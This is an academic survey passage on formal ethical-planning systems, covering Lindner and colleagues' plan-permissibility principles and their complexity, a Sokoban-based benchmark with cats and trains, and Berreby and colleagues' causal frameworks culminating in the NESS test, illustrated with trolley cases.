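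Finally, the method needs a rule for plans with missing actions. Planners normally reject a sequence if any action in it is impossible, such as handing over a cup the robot never picked up. To find out what would have happened without some action, Lindner and colleagues instead skip any later action whose precondition fails and continue with the rest. The agent does not make a new plan, so it carries out the remaining steps even though some may now have different effects.

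### The subset-deletion test

The do-no-harm principle for plans reads as follows. A plan π is permissible if and only if, for every fact v = d,

if v = d holds in the final state of π and u(v = d) < 0, then v = d also holds in the final state of every plan π′ that results from replacing some of the actions in π with empty ones.

A harm counts against a plan if the agent could have avoided it by skipping some of the plan's actions. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ versions, from the complete plan to doing nothing.

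In the switch case, the only action in the plan "pull" is pulling the lever. The one man dies if the bystander pulls it and would live if the bystander skipped that action, so the principle forbids the plan. If the bystander does nothing, the five die, but there is no action to skip, so the principle permits doing nothing. HERA's do-no-harm principle gives the same verdicts.

Testing subsets of a plan's actions, not only single actions, also catches harms that have two sufficient causes within the plan. If a robot turns on two taps and leaves them running, and either alone would flood the kitchen, skipping one action would not prevent the flood, but skipping both would.

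The test considers each harm separately, so the five deaths that would follow from skipping the pull don't count in the plan's favour.

### Harm healed later and harm brought back

The definition covers only harm in the final state, so it allows harm that the agent repairs before the end. If the fire exit is clear at the start, and the robot blocks it and then clears it, the final state contains no harm to test, so the plan is permissible.

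The opposite order gives a less obvious result. Suppose that the boxes are already blocking the exit. The robot clears them away to clean the floor and then puts them back. Nobody is worse off at the end than at the beginning, yet the principle forbids the plan:

| Steps that the robot carries out | Exit at the end |
|---|---|
| Clear the exit, put the boxes back | Blocked |
| Clear the exit only | Clear |
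| Put the boxes back only | Blocked |
| Neither | Blocked |

One of the three shorter versions leaves the exit clear, so the blocked exit counts as avoidable harm. Lindner and colleagues accept this consequence. The exit is clear after the robot's first step, and the second step then blocks it. A test that compared the plan only with doing nothing would permit the plan.

Weld and Etzioni's earlier do-no-harm principle (1994) tolerates harm in the final state if that harm was already present at the start. One version also forbids harm even if the agent later repairs it. A modeller can reproduce this stricter treatment of temporary harm in Lindner and colleagues' system by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true from then on.

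A small change to the switch case shows that the test can forbid a plan that makes no difference to the outcome. If the trolley advances at times 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the bystander has time to pull the lever twice. After two pulls the lever is back where it started, and the five die just as if he had done nothing. The principle permits doing nothing but forbids pulling twice, because skipping one pull would have saved the five. It would also forbid pulling only once, since that kills the one man.

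### Asimov's law

The do-no-harm principle never requires a rescue, so Lindner and colleagues add a stricter one. They name it after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Under the Asimovian principle, a plan is permissible only if no other plan would have prevented any of the harms in its final state. The comparison covers all alternative plans, not just shorter versions of the same plan.

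The principle forbids both options in the switch case. It forbids pulling the lever because doing nothing would have saved the one man, and it forbids doing nothing because pulling the lever would have saved the five. The principle does not require a single alternative that avoids every harm, so it can forbid every option the agent has.

This verdict depends on a loose use of the word "plan". Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence that reaches the goal, and the goal in the switch case is that the five survive. Doing nothing does not achieve that, so by this definition it is not a plan and could not count as an alternative to pulling the lever, and the Asimovian principle would permit the pull. However, they treat doing nothing as a plan throughout their discussion, and their procedure for checking the principle searches for any sequence that avoids the harm, whether or not it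 reaches the original goal.

Every plan that the Asimovian principle permits also passes the do-no-harm principle, because if no plan could have prevented a harm, skipping actions in the original plan could not have prevented it either.

### Harm as a means within a plan

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle needs a definition of a means. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), in a workshop version of the paper with the same title, explain why the order of events is not enough to define one. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 definition, one effect is a means to another if an action needs the first effect and a later action produces the second. The robot needs Bob to want tea in order to serve him, and it serves Alice afterwards, so Bob's wanting tea counts as a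 means to Alice's having tea, even though she would have had hers whatever Bob wanted.

Lindner and colleagues instead delete effects and keep the actions in the plan. A fact is a means to part of the goal if the plan achieves that part but would not if the fact were deleted from the effects of some of the plan's actions. Without Bob's wish for tea, the robot skips serving him but still serves Alice, so his wish is a means only to his own tea.

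The definition has to consider different combinations of deletions. If a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle, both light the room, so an object in it stays visible unless both effects are deleted. But deleting every occurrence of an effect can hide a means. Pressing a toggle switch twice leaves the light as it was, and so does deleting both presses, but deleting only one changes the result.

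A plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle if no harm in its final state is a means to the goal. Pulling the lever passes, because the five survive whether or not the one man dies. In the footbridge case, the push has a single effect, which changes the big man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". The trolley kills the five if he is still on the bridge. Deleting the push's effect keeps him on the bridge and the five die, so his death is a means. This verdict depends on representing his fall and his death as one fact.

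Taken literally, the definition also has a gap. It deletes effects only from the plan's own actions, but in the switch model the man's death is an effect of the exogenous event *advance*, not of the action *pull*. This makes no difference in the switch case, but it would if the side track looped back to the main one and only the collision with the man stopped the trolley from reaching the five. His death would then clearly be useful, but no action in the plan would have it as an effect to delete. A preliminary definition in the 2018 version avoids the problem by explicitly mentioning exogenous actions.

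A plan can satisfy the do-no-harm principle and still violate the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, which seems looser. Lindner and colleagues construct an example in which an action makes two facts true, p and h, and h is harmful. An event then achieves the goal if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true in any case. The do-no-harm principle permits the plan because the goal and the harm would both come about even without the action. But if the action made only p true, p and h would differ and the agent would miss the goal. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the plan.

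### Double effect for plans

The principle of double effect applies HERA's five conditions to the whole plan. Condition 1, which by itself is the deontological principle, now requires that no action in the plan is bad in itself. The plan's goal replaces the list of intentions in conditions 2 and 3. Condition 4 forbids any harm in the final state that is a means to the goal, and condition 5 adds up the utilities of all the facts in the final state.

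Pulling the lever satisfies all five conditions. The push satisfies conditions 2, 3 and 5. It fails condition 1 because Lindner and colleagues give it a utility of −1, and condition 4 because the man's death is a means.

The next table lists the verdicts on the switch case. Lindner and colleagues state all of them except those on doing nothing under the deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect principles, which follow from the definitions.

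| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

Double effect forbids doing nothing because the final state adds up to −4, whereas HERA's sum for refraining is 0.

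If the entire final state is added up, events beyond the agent's control can decide the verdict. Suppose that five other people die elsewhere at the same time, whatever the bystander does, and that the modeller includes their deaths at −5. Pulling the lever then gives a total of 4 − 5 = −1, so double effect forbids it. Including enough unrelated good events can instead make a disproportionate sacrifice permissible. HERA's condition 5 avoids both results.

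### How hard the principles are to check

Lindner and colleagues also determine how much computation it takes to check a given plan against each principle. They classify the principles by how the worst-case computation grows with the size of the task.

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For problems in NP, a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence is hard. For problems in co-NP, the same is true of a "no" answer. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A class's complete problems are the hardest ones in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for the complete problems of these three classes, but nobody has proved it.

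| Principle | Complexity | What a checker may have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial time | Each action in the plan, once |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete | Every way of skipping actions |
| Do no instrumental harm | co-NP-complete | Every way of deleting a harmful effect |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | Every way of deleting a harmful effect |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every state that the agent could reach |
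| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every plan that could avoid a harm |

For the deontological principle, a program reads through the plan and looks for an action with negative utility.

To show that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle, it is enough to identify one harm and one set of actions that, if skipped, would have avoided it. A computer can check this quickly by running the plan without those actions, so deciding whether a plan satisfies the principle is in co-NP. Lindner and colleagues show that this problem is as hard as any in that class by translating 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about plans. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives.

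In the translation, a harm exists from the start. The plan first sets every variable to true, then records which conditions hold, then removes the harm if all of them hold, and finally brings the harm back. Skipping the step that sets a variable leaves it false. The harm is therefore avoidable exactly if some choice of variables to skip satisfies every condition and the agent also skips the last step. (As printed, the step that should remove the harm sets it instead, which would make it unavoidable. The argument works once one corrects that symbol.)

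For example, the two conditions could be "x or y" and "not x or not y", which are shorter than real 3SAT conditions but work in the same way. The complete plan makes x and y true, so the second condition fails and the harm is never removed. Skipping only the last step therefore does not avoid the harm. Skipping only the step for x satisfies both conditions and removes the harm, but the last step brings it back. Skipping both steps avoids the harm, so a checker that removed one action at a time would wrongly permit this plan.

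The proof for the do-no-instrumental-harm principle is a sketch that deletes effects instead of actions. Double effect is as hard to check as condition 4, because the other four conditions are easy to check. Lindner and colleagues give the goal a utility of 2, which outweighs the harm of −1, so that condition 5 does not forbid the plan for a different reason.

The utilitarian principle is harder to check because the alternatives are no longer limited to versions of the given plan. The proof starts with an arbitrary planning problem and adds two good facts, each worth 1. One action can achieve the first fact at any time, and another can achieve the second only after the agent has solved the original problem. The plan that achieves only the first fact has a utility of 1, and it is optimal unless the original problem has a solution. A program that could check the utilitarian principle could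 therefore determine whether a given planning problem is solvable, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

In the proof for the Asimovian principle, the harm is failure to reach a goal. If the goal is not true at the start, doing nothing is impermissible if and only if some plan reaches the goal. (One sentence of the printed proof reverses this condition.) Checking whether doing nothing is impermissible is therefore as hard as checking whether such a plan exists.

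Complexity results for other formal systems are similar. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, but that deciding whether a better one exists is PSPACE-complete. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm using a more elaborate definition of actual cause and finds that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete, where DP combines an NP condition with a co-NP one. It adds that this probably won't be a major obstacle in practice, because real problems often have symmetries that make them easier.

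Stenseke (2023) is more pessimistic in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. He describes the existing work on plans as being at an early stage, and concludes from a broader analysis that perfect moral machines are impossible, partly because there are so many possible plans. His practical concern is decisions under time pressure, such as those of a self-driving ambulance, where a machine may have to settle for a good enough answer.

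### A student benchmark with cats and trains

Milan Benninger, a master's student at Freiburg supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, tried to generate permissible plans instead of only checking finished ones. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018) describes the project, which covers only the do-no-harm principle.

Benninger modified A*, a standard search method that builds up plans step by step and always continues with the most promising one. A* ranks a partial plan by its cost so far, g, plus an estimate of the remaining cost, h. Benninger added a penalty:

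f = g + w × m + h

Here m is the number of avoidable harms in the current state and w is a weight he set to 10 in the basic version. The penalty steers the search away from states with avoidable harm but does not exclude them, because a later action may still undo the harm. When the search reaches the goal, the program applies the subset-deletion test and rejects the plan if the test finds avoidable harm.

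The test problems come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added cats, which die if the player steps or pushes a crate onto their square, and trains, which crash if a crate is on the track when they pass. Both outcomes count as harm. Every move carries a penalty of 1.

He compared ordinary A* with five moral versions, each with and without a standard heuristic. The times in the table are for searches without the heuristic. The moral version shown here uses no penalty during the search and tests only plans that reach the goal.

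| Problem | Main difficulty | Cost, A* | Cost, moral | Time, A* | Time, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An avoidable train crash | 8 | 10 | 0.001 s | 0.002 s |
| 2 | A cat, and a crash that nobody can prevent | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.035 s |
| 3 | A cat in the way of a short solution | 5 | 22 | 0.001 s | 0.216 s |
| 4 | Problem 3 with a crash that nobody can prevent | 5 | 22 | 0.001 s | 851 s |

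Ordinary A* lets the train crash in Problem 1 and kills the cat in the other three. In Problems 3 and 4, sparing the cat takes 22 moves instead of 5.

Problems 3 and 4 have plans of the same length, but Problem 4 takes about 4,000 times as long. In Problem 3, the successful plan ends without any harm, so the program can accept it without testing alternatives. In Problem 4, the train crashes at time 1 whatever the player does, so the program can accept a plan only after confirming that no combination of skipped moves would have prevented the crash. A plan of 22 moves has 2²² = 4,194,304 versions. If checking them takes up most of the 851 seconds, a plan of 30 moves would take about two and a half days at the same rate, and one of 40 moves about seven years.

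The program can often reject forbidden plans much more quickly. It tries doing nothing first, and if the player killed the cat, that alternative is enough to show that the death was avoidable. In the 851-second run, the program examined 4,674 plans that reached the goal and rejected nearly all of them almost immediately. This is why testing only finished plans worked better than the more careful search. A search that tests every partial plan on the way to a 22-move solution has to consider at least 2²³ − 2 = 8,388,606 versions, even if it never tries a wrong move.

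The fastest version on Problem 4 took 744 seconds. It used the number of harms in the current state as its penalty, without checking whether the player had caused them, and ran the full test only at the end. Three of the five moral versions did not solve Problem 4 within an hour, and two of those also failed on Problem 3. Benninger writes that these versions found the right plan for all four problems, but his tables contradict this.

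He suggests forbidding temporary harm. The search could then discard a plan as soon as it caused avoidable harm, instead of keeping it in case a later step repaired the damage. That would make the program faster, but it would also forbid the robot from blocking the fire exit for a few minutes.

### When fixed parameters hide an alternative

Benninger also found that the verdict can depend on how the modeller describes the actions. His example is a small Sokoban problem with two crates. Coordinates give the column, then the row, with rows counted from the top.

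- The player is at (1, 3).
- One crate is at (2, 2), on a track that a train will use at time 3.
- The other crate is at (3, 2), just below the goal square at (3, 1).

The player moves right twice and then pushes up. This puts the second crate on the goal square but leaves the first one on the track, and the train crashes.

If the player skips the first move and follows the rest of the plan, he moves right once and ends up below the first crate. He then pushes that crate up, off the track. This shorter plan prevents the crash, so the do-no-harm principle should forbid the original plan.

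The planner permits the plan. Before searching, it fixes all the parameters of each action, so the second action is "move right from (2, 3) to (3, 3)" rather than just "move right". If the player skips the first move, he is still at (1, 3), so the second action is impossible and the planner skips it too. The push is also tied to particular squares, so it fails as well. If he skips the second move, the push fails for the same reason, and also because pushing a crate onto a goal square is a separate action from pushing it onto any other square. In every version the planner tests, the first crate stays where it is and the train crashes, so the harm looks unavoidable.

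To fix this, Benninger rewrote the actions so that "move right" and "push up" depend on where the player is at the time. The planner then rejects the plan and finds a harmless five-step plan, in which the player moves right, pushes the first crate up off the track, walks around it and pushes it to the right, onto the goal square.

With the repair, the planner took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07 to translate the problem into its internal format, and Benninger estimated that the harder problems would take several hours. He therefore ran the benchmark with the fixed parameters, which means its checks could have missed avoidable harm of this kind.

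Permitting the three-step plan is less clearly a mistake. The first crate is on the track from the start, and the train would crash even if the player never moved. He neither puts the crate there nor undoes a rescue. The definition forbids his plan only because skipping some of its actions would have cleared the track by luck. Under the fixed parameters, the verdict is closer to the ordinary idea that someone who makes no difference to a crash has not caused it. Both descriptions produce the same movements on the board, and Lindner and colleagues' definition includes no rule for choosing between them.

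### The 2018, 2019 and 2020 versions

The 2018 workshop version does not include the Asimovian principle. Its do-no-harm test deletes actions, while the 2019 paper's test replaces them with empty ones. The difference matters when events have fixed times. Suppose the bystander waves at time 0 and pulls the lever at time 1, too late to save the five. Deleting the wave moves the pull forward to time 0, which saves them, so their deaths count as avoidable. Replacing the wave with an empty action leaves the pull at time 1, and the five still die.

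The journal article, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (2020), appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*. Lindner gives the abstracts of all three versions in *Felix Lindner Publications*. The 2020 abstract repeats the 2019 one almost word for word and adds no new principle or result.

Later papers reuse the definitions mainly to explain verdicts. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), which Lindner co-wrote, extracts reasons for verdicts on plans much as HERA does for single actions. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) restates the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm principles for the same purpose.

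Mainstream planners have not adopted such tests. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, write that existing planning tools provide little support for ethical awareness. In their prototype, a user supplies a planning problem and broad principles such as beneficence or privacy, and a language model proposes specific rules. The user reviews and ranks these rules before passing them to the planner.

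## ACE and its predecessors: tracing causes through events

HERA and its extension to plans identify causes by removing something, such as an action or an effect, and working out what would have happened without it. Berreby and colleagues, at Sorbonne University in Paris, instead wrote programs that record which event made which fact true and which facts triggered which event, then follow these links from an action to a harm. The group revised its definition of a causal link several times between 2015 and 2022, and the revisions affect some of the verdicts.

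### Causal paths in the 2015 system

A modeller lists each event's effects and preconditions, and the program derives the causal links. One rule leads from events to fluents:

Consequence(E, F) ← Effect(E, F), Occurs(E, T), Holds(F, T+1)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and", so fluent F is a consequence of event E if F is one of E's effects, E occurs at some time, and F is true one step later. A matching rule links fluents to events by making an event a consequence of every precondition that holds when it occurs. Another rule chains these links together, so a causal path alternates between events and fluents.

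Berreby and colleagues put the switch case and the footbridge case into one model. The five are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent must either throw the switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track, so the program never evaluates doing nothing. If the agent throws the switch, the published trace runs as follows:

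| Time | Where the train is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main track, section 0 | The agent throws the switch, and the train also runs forward |
| 1 | Side track, section 0, and main track, section 1 | The train runs along the side track |
| 2 | Side track, section 1 | The train runs on |
| 3 | Side track, section 2 | The train runs on |
| 4 | Side track, section 3 | The train hits the one person |

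The causal path leads from the switch to the train's position on the side track, then through each run of the train to its next position, and finally to the crash.

At time 1 the train is in two places, because throwing the switch moves it to the side track while the rule that drives trains forward also moves it along the main track. The program removes the duplicate by giving another event priority over the duplicate's next move. Otherwise the duplicate would have reached the five at time 4, and both groups would have died.

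### Prevention and the double-effect rules

A path like this doesn't explain why the five survive, because no event brings their survival about. Berreby and colleagues therefore define prevention separately. An event E1 prevents an event E2 if three conditions hold:

- E1 ends a fluent that E2 needs, or a fluent from which a chain of effects and preconditions leads to E2.
- All of E2's other preconditions hold.
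- E2 does not occur.

Throwing the switch ends the fluent "the train is on section 0 of the main track". A chain of possible runs leads from section 0 to section 4, where the five are standing. They stay there, but no crash occurs, so throwing the switch prevents the crash. The program derives this without simulating what would have happened if the agent had left the switch alone.

For the moral evaluation, the modeller marks some fluents as rights, such as being alive. An event is undesirable if it ends a right and desirable if it establishes one. The program has no separate record of the agent's intentions. Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, so the same rules cover both conditions of double effect. The following rule forbids the push:

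Impermissible(A) ← Occurs(A, T), Consequence(A, E1), Prevents(E1, E2), Undesirable(E1), Undesirable(E2)

Under this rule, an action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that prevents another bad event. The push puts the onlooker on section 2, where the train hits him at time 2. That crash stops the train and so prevents the crash with the five. When the agent throws the switch, the crash on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule does not apply.

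The verdict on the push depends on how the modeller divides events. In this model, a single crash both stops the train and kills the onlooker. If the modeller splits the crash into a collision that stops the train and a death that follows, no single event both prevents the five deaths and ends a right. The rule then no longer applies, and the program permits the push. HERA's verdict on the footbridge case changes in the same way when a modeller adds a variable for the collision.

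Berreby and colleagues give four rules about means, one for each combination of causing and preventing, but two of them can never apply. Both require the action to prevent a good event, which means the event never happens. But they also require that event to cause or prevent something else, which only an event that happens can do. An agent can therefore prevent something good as a means to a further good without violating these rules.

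The proportionality condition compares the number of people involved in one bad event with the number involved in one good event or one event that the action prevents. It handles the switch case correctly, and forbids pulling the switch if five people are on the side track and one is on the main track. But it doesn't add up the people across events. Suppose an action causes three separate accidents that kill two people each, and prevents one that would have killed five. Every comparison is two against five, so the program permits an action that kills six people to save five.

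### The objection that these causes are syntactic

Lindner and colleagues criticise the 2015 system for finding causes syntactically instead of with counterfactuals. The program does take its causal links from the modeller's lists of effects and preconditions. Berreby and colleagues chose this approach to handle preemption.

The objection is strongest for prevention. Suppose the train also needs a running engine to move, and the engine is off. The train will never reach the five, whatever the agent does. Throwing the switch still ends the train's position on section 0, the lists contain a chain from there to the crash, and the five are standing on section 4. The program therefore classifies throwing the switch as preventing their deaths. Its rule checks the other preconditions of the crash but not those of the steps leading to it.

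The engine case is a counterexample to Berreby and colleagues' claim that their conditions guarantee that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. The mistake matters morally because, if the modeller gives the switch some other way of killing the person on the side track, a rescue that never took place can justify that person's death.

### Separating facts from values: the 2017 framework

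The next version divides the program into exchangeable parts. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, describe four models:

- The action model works out which events occur and which fluents hold at each time.
- The causal model traces the links between them.
- The model of the good determines how good or bad each event is.
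- The model of the right applies a moral principle and permits or forbids the action.

The action and causal models contain no moral information.

The 2017 causal rules join two links in a chain only if the second occurs after the first. The 2015 rules did not check this order, so a cause could come after its effect. Suppose a gate is open in the morning and a dog gets out. The gate then swings shut, and the wind blows it open again in the evening. The wind makes the fluent "the gate is open" true, and that fluent was a precondition of the escape, so the 2015 rules make the evening wind a cause of the morning escape.

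The model of the good can use rights or values. Under a theory of rights, an event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good if it does not. Under a theory of values, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and otherwise neutral. To score an event, the program multiplies the number of people by a weight for their group and a weight for the right or value involved. It then subtracts the scores of the bad events from those of the good events.

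Berreby and colleagues test the framework on the case of a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. One treatment, Gamma, cures 50 patients, but 30 others die, and 30 of the cures depend on their organs.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
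| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The totals differ because an unchanged patient counts as neutral for helpfulness but good for the right to life. The next table lists the treatments each principle permits.

| Principle | If the good is helpfulness | If the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | All | All |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
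| Benefits at least equal to costs | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All | All |
| No killing | None | None |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

The rule against killing is the framework's closest equivalent to the do-no-harm principle. Double effect forbids Gamma under both theories because the deaths are a means to the cures. Its verdict on Alpha changes with the theory of the good. (The printed double-effect rule refers to the benefits-and-costs principle by a name that no other rule uses. The published verdicts require the two names to match.)

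The theory of rights has a drawback that doesn't appear with these treatments. Suppose a treatment kills 50 patients and leaves the other 50 unchanged. The total is 50 − 50 = 0, the deaths are not a means to anything, and giving the treatment violates no right. Double effect therefore permits the treatment, even though it cures nobody.

The rules printed in 2017 also leave out prevention. In the switch case with a right to life, they give throwing the switch one morally relevant consequence, the death on the side track, and a total of −1. Double effect then forbids throwing the switch, which it permitted in 2015. To restore the earlier verdict, the modeller has to add an event in which the five go unharmed, much as the medical example does for patients who remain unchanged.

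### Four causal relations in the 2018 system

Prevention returned a year later. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, distinguish causal links within one course of events from comparisons with other courses that events could have taken. Within a single course, they define four relations between an earlier event and a later one:

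| | The later event is exogenous | The later event is an agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event helps to bring it about | Causes | Enables |
| The earlier event stops it | Prevents | Excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat then harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Choices include omissions, which the system represents as events.

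Causing carries over from one link to the next, but enabling does not, so John does not cause the harm that Pat does. Berreby and colleagues note that legal philosophers disagree on this point. Michael Moore, like H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, holds that someone who merely enables another's wrong does not cause it, while John Gardner counts complicity as a cause. Adding one rule makes the program treat complicity as Gardner does. That rule, combined with a do-no-harm principle, would forbid John from telling Pat where Sam is.

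### Comparing courses of events

The program can then test a link between a choice and an outcome against alternatives that share the same history up to the choice. Berreby and colleagues define four properties:

| Property | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | The outcome disappears if the agent reverses the choice and everything else stays the same as far as possible | A man who would not have killed himself if the state had granted him asylum |
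| Cruciality | The outcome occurs in no alternative without the choice | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early |
| Extrinsic necessity | The outcome occurs in every alternative without the choice | Someone keeps money from the floor that another person would otherwise have kept |
| Elicited necessity | The outcome occurs in every alternative with the choice | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can turn it off |

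Counterfactual validity is close to HERA's but-for test, except that the program applies it only to pairs that already have a causal link. It also assumes that agents don't take up any new options that the reversal opens. The other three properties require a search through every combination of choices. Ten independent yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of events.

In one of their examples, Paul finds an injured driver after a car crash. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul does not call, the driver recovers only partly, but Paul can then help with muscle rehabilitation, which also leads to a full recovery.

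Under these definitions, the call is counterfactually valid, because without it, and with no new choices, the driver recovers only partly. It is not crucial, because rehabilitation could also lead to a full recovery. The recovery is not extrinsically necessary, because Paul could skip both the call and the rehabilitation. But the call makes the recovery necessary, because no later choice in the example can undo it.

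A crucial choice is always counterfactually valid, because an outcome that occurs in no alternative without the choice is also absent from the particular alternative that counterfactual validity examines. If a choice is counterfactually valid, the outcome cannot be extrinsically necessary, because it does not occur in every alternative without the choice.

Berreby and colleagues expect extrinsic necessity to reduce an agent's responsibility and the other three properties to increase it. The least obvious case is an outcome that is certain without the choice but avoidable with it. Suppose a patient will certainly die without a risky operation, and dies because of the operation. The surgeon caused the death, but the operation was the patient's only chance of survival.

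Their example of the money does not quite fit their own definition. Extrinsic necessity requires the outcome to occur no matter what any agent does, and the other person could have left the money on the floor. The loss is necessary only if the modeller treats that person's behaviour as an exogenous event. A gang member's claim that a colleague would have committed the murder anyway has the same problem, since the colleague could have refused.

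These tests identify the false rescue from the train with its engine off. Under the 2018 causal rules, the switch still counts as preventing the crash, but the crash wouldn't occur without the switch either, so the link fails counterfactual validity. Whether this affects the moral verdict depends on the harm principle, since the 2018 system labels causal links without specifying how a principle should use the labels.

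### The NESS test for events

In 2018, Berreby and colleagues left preemption and overdetermination to future work. Their search also allows only one choice at a time, so it cannot represent two factories that start production simultaneously. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) uses the framework's current name and deals with concurrent actions. A short 2022 paper, *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Decision Making Contexts*, replaced the causal definition with a formal version of Wright's NESS test. Sarmiento and colleagues extended that paper and translated the definition into an answer set program.

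Sarmiento and colleagues chose the NESS test because they want to settle questions of cause before questions of responsibility. Wright divides a legal inquiry into three stages: determining whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or remove liability. Only the second is purely factual. Sarmiento and colleagues object that Halpern's definition mixes in other considerations, because it holds variables at values that may conflict with the model's equations. They quote a talk in which Halpern concedes that he is "sort of violating the way the world works".

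To find the causes of a fact or a combination of facts, their definition works backwards:

1. Find a smallest set of true facts that is sufficient for the result. If several such sets exist, consider each of them.
2. For each fact in the set, find the event that made it true. The fact must have been false just before the event and must have stayed true ever since.
3. If that event is exogenous, look for the causes of the conditions that triggered it, and repeat.
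4. Stop at an agent's action, or at a fact that was already true at the start.

Their main example is the village that loses its drinking water to pollution from two factories. Waste from the loudspeaker factory always pollutes the river's source, a lake. Waste from the medicine factory does so only because its treatment plant is out of order. If both factories start at time 0, the events are:

| Time | Event | Result at the next time |
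|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start production | Both kinds of waste exist |
| 1 | Waste flows into the lake | Pollution is above the limit |
| 2 | The village's water plant fails | The village has no water |

The search starts with the lack of water and leads back to the plant's failure, then the excess pollution, then the discharge. The loudspeaker waste alone was sufficient to trigger the discharge, and so was the combination of the medicine waste and the broken treatment plant. Both factory launches and the initial fault in the treatment plant are therefore causes.

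If the medicine factory starts one step later, its waste flows into the lake at time 2, when pollution is already above the limit. The discharge changes nothing, so the search finds only the loudspeaker factory. The earlier rules don't check whether an effect was already present, so the 2018 rules also count the medicine factory as a cause if one models each discharge as a separate event.

The requirement that a fact stay true also corrects the earlier rules. Suppose a postman opens the gate, the owner shuts it, the wind blows it open again, and then the dog gets out. Under the 2017 and 2018 rules, both the postman and the wind are causes of the escape. The 2022 definition excludes the postman because the owner shut the gate after the postman had opened it.

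Sarmiento and colleagues make a similar point with an electric circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A person is attached to electrodes, and current flows if the power source is on and at least one of three switches is closed. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At time 0, someone opens it and someone else closes switch 2. At time 1, two others close switch 3 and turn on the power, and the person receives a shock at time 2.

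The definition identifies three causes of the shock: closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) would include the initial position of switch 1, although that switch was open when the current flowed. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out switch 3 because switch 2 was closed first. They decided that the order might affect who is responsible but not what caused the shock.

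### What the proofs establish

The program expresses the definition in rules such as this one:

direct_ness(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T)

Here ":-" means "if", o stands for "occurs" and h for "holds". An event E at time T is a direct NESS cause of F holding at the next time step if E made F true. The program derives "initiated" only if F was false beforehand. Another rule keeps E as a cause for as long as F stays true. Other rules pass causes through combinations of facts and from one event to the next.

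Causes persist in this way only for single facts. If they also persisted for combinations of facts, a switch that someone had since opened could remain a cause of the current just because another switch had kept the current flowing.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program is sound, meaning that every cause it finds satisfies the definition, and complete, meaning that it finds every cause that does. The proofs assume that the modeller writes each condition as a list of alternatives without redundant entries. They also take the definition and the model as given, so they don't establish that the NESS test is the right account of causation or that the description of the river is accurate. They do rule out the kind of gap found in the 2015 system, where the rule for prevention did not work as intended.

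### Prevention after 2022

A do-no-harm principle needs a list of the harms that an action causes, and the 2022 definition provides one. If the principle counts the loss of water as a harm, it forbids both factory managers to start production at the same time. In the switch case, the definition attributes the one death to the bystander, so the principle forbids throwing the switch.

Double effect also depends on an action's good effects, which this definition misses here. The five are alive at the start and no event changes that, so the search for the cause of their survival ends at the initial situation rather than at the switch. Under this definition, throwing the switch causes one death and no survivals, so a double-effect principle that relied on the definition alone would have no good effect to outweigh the death.

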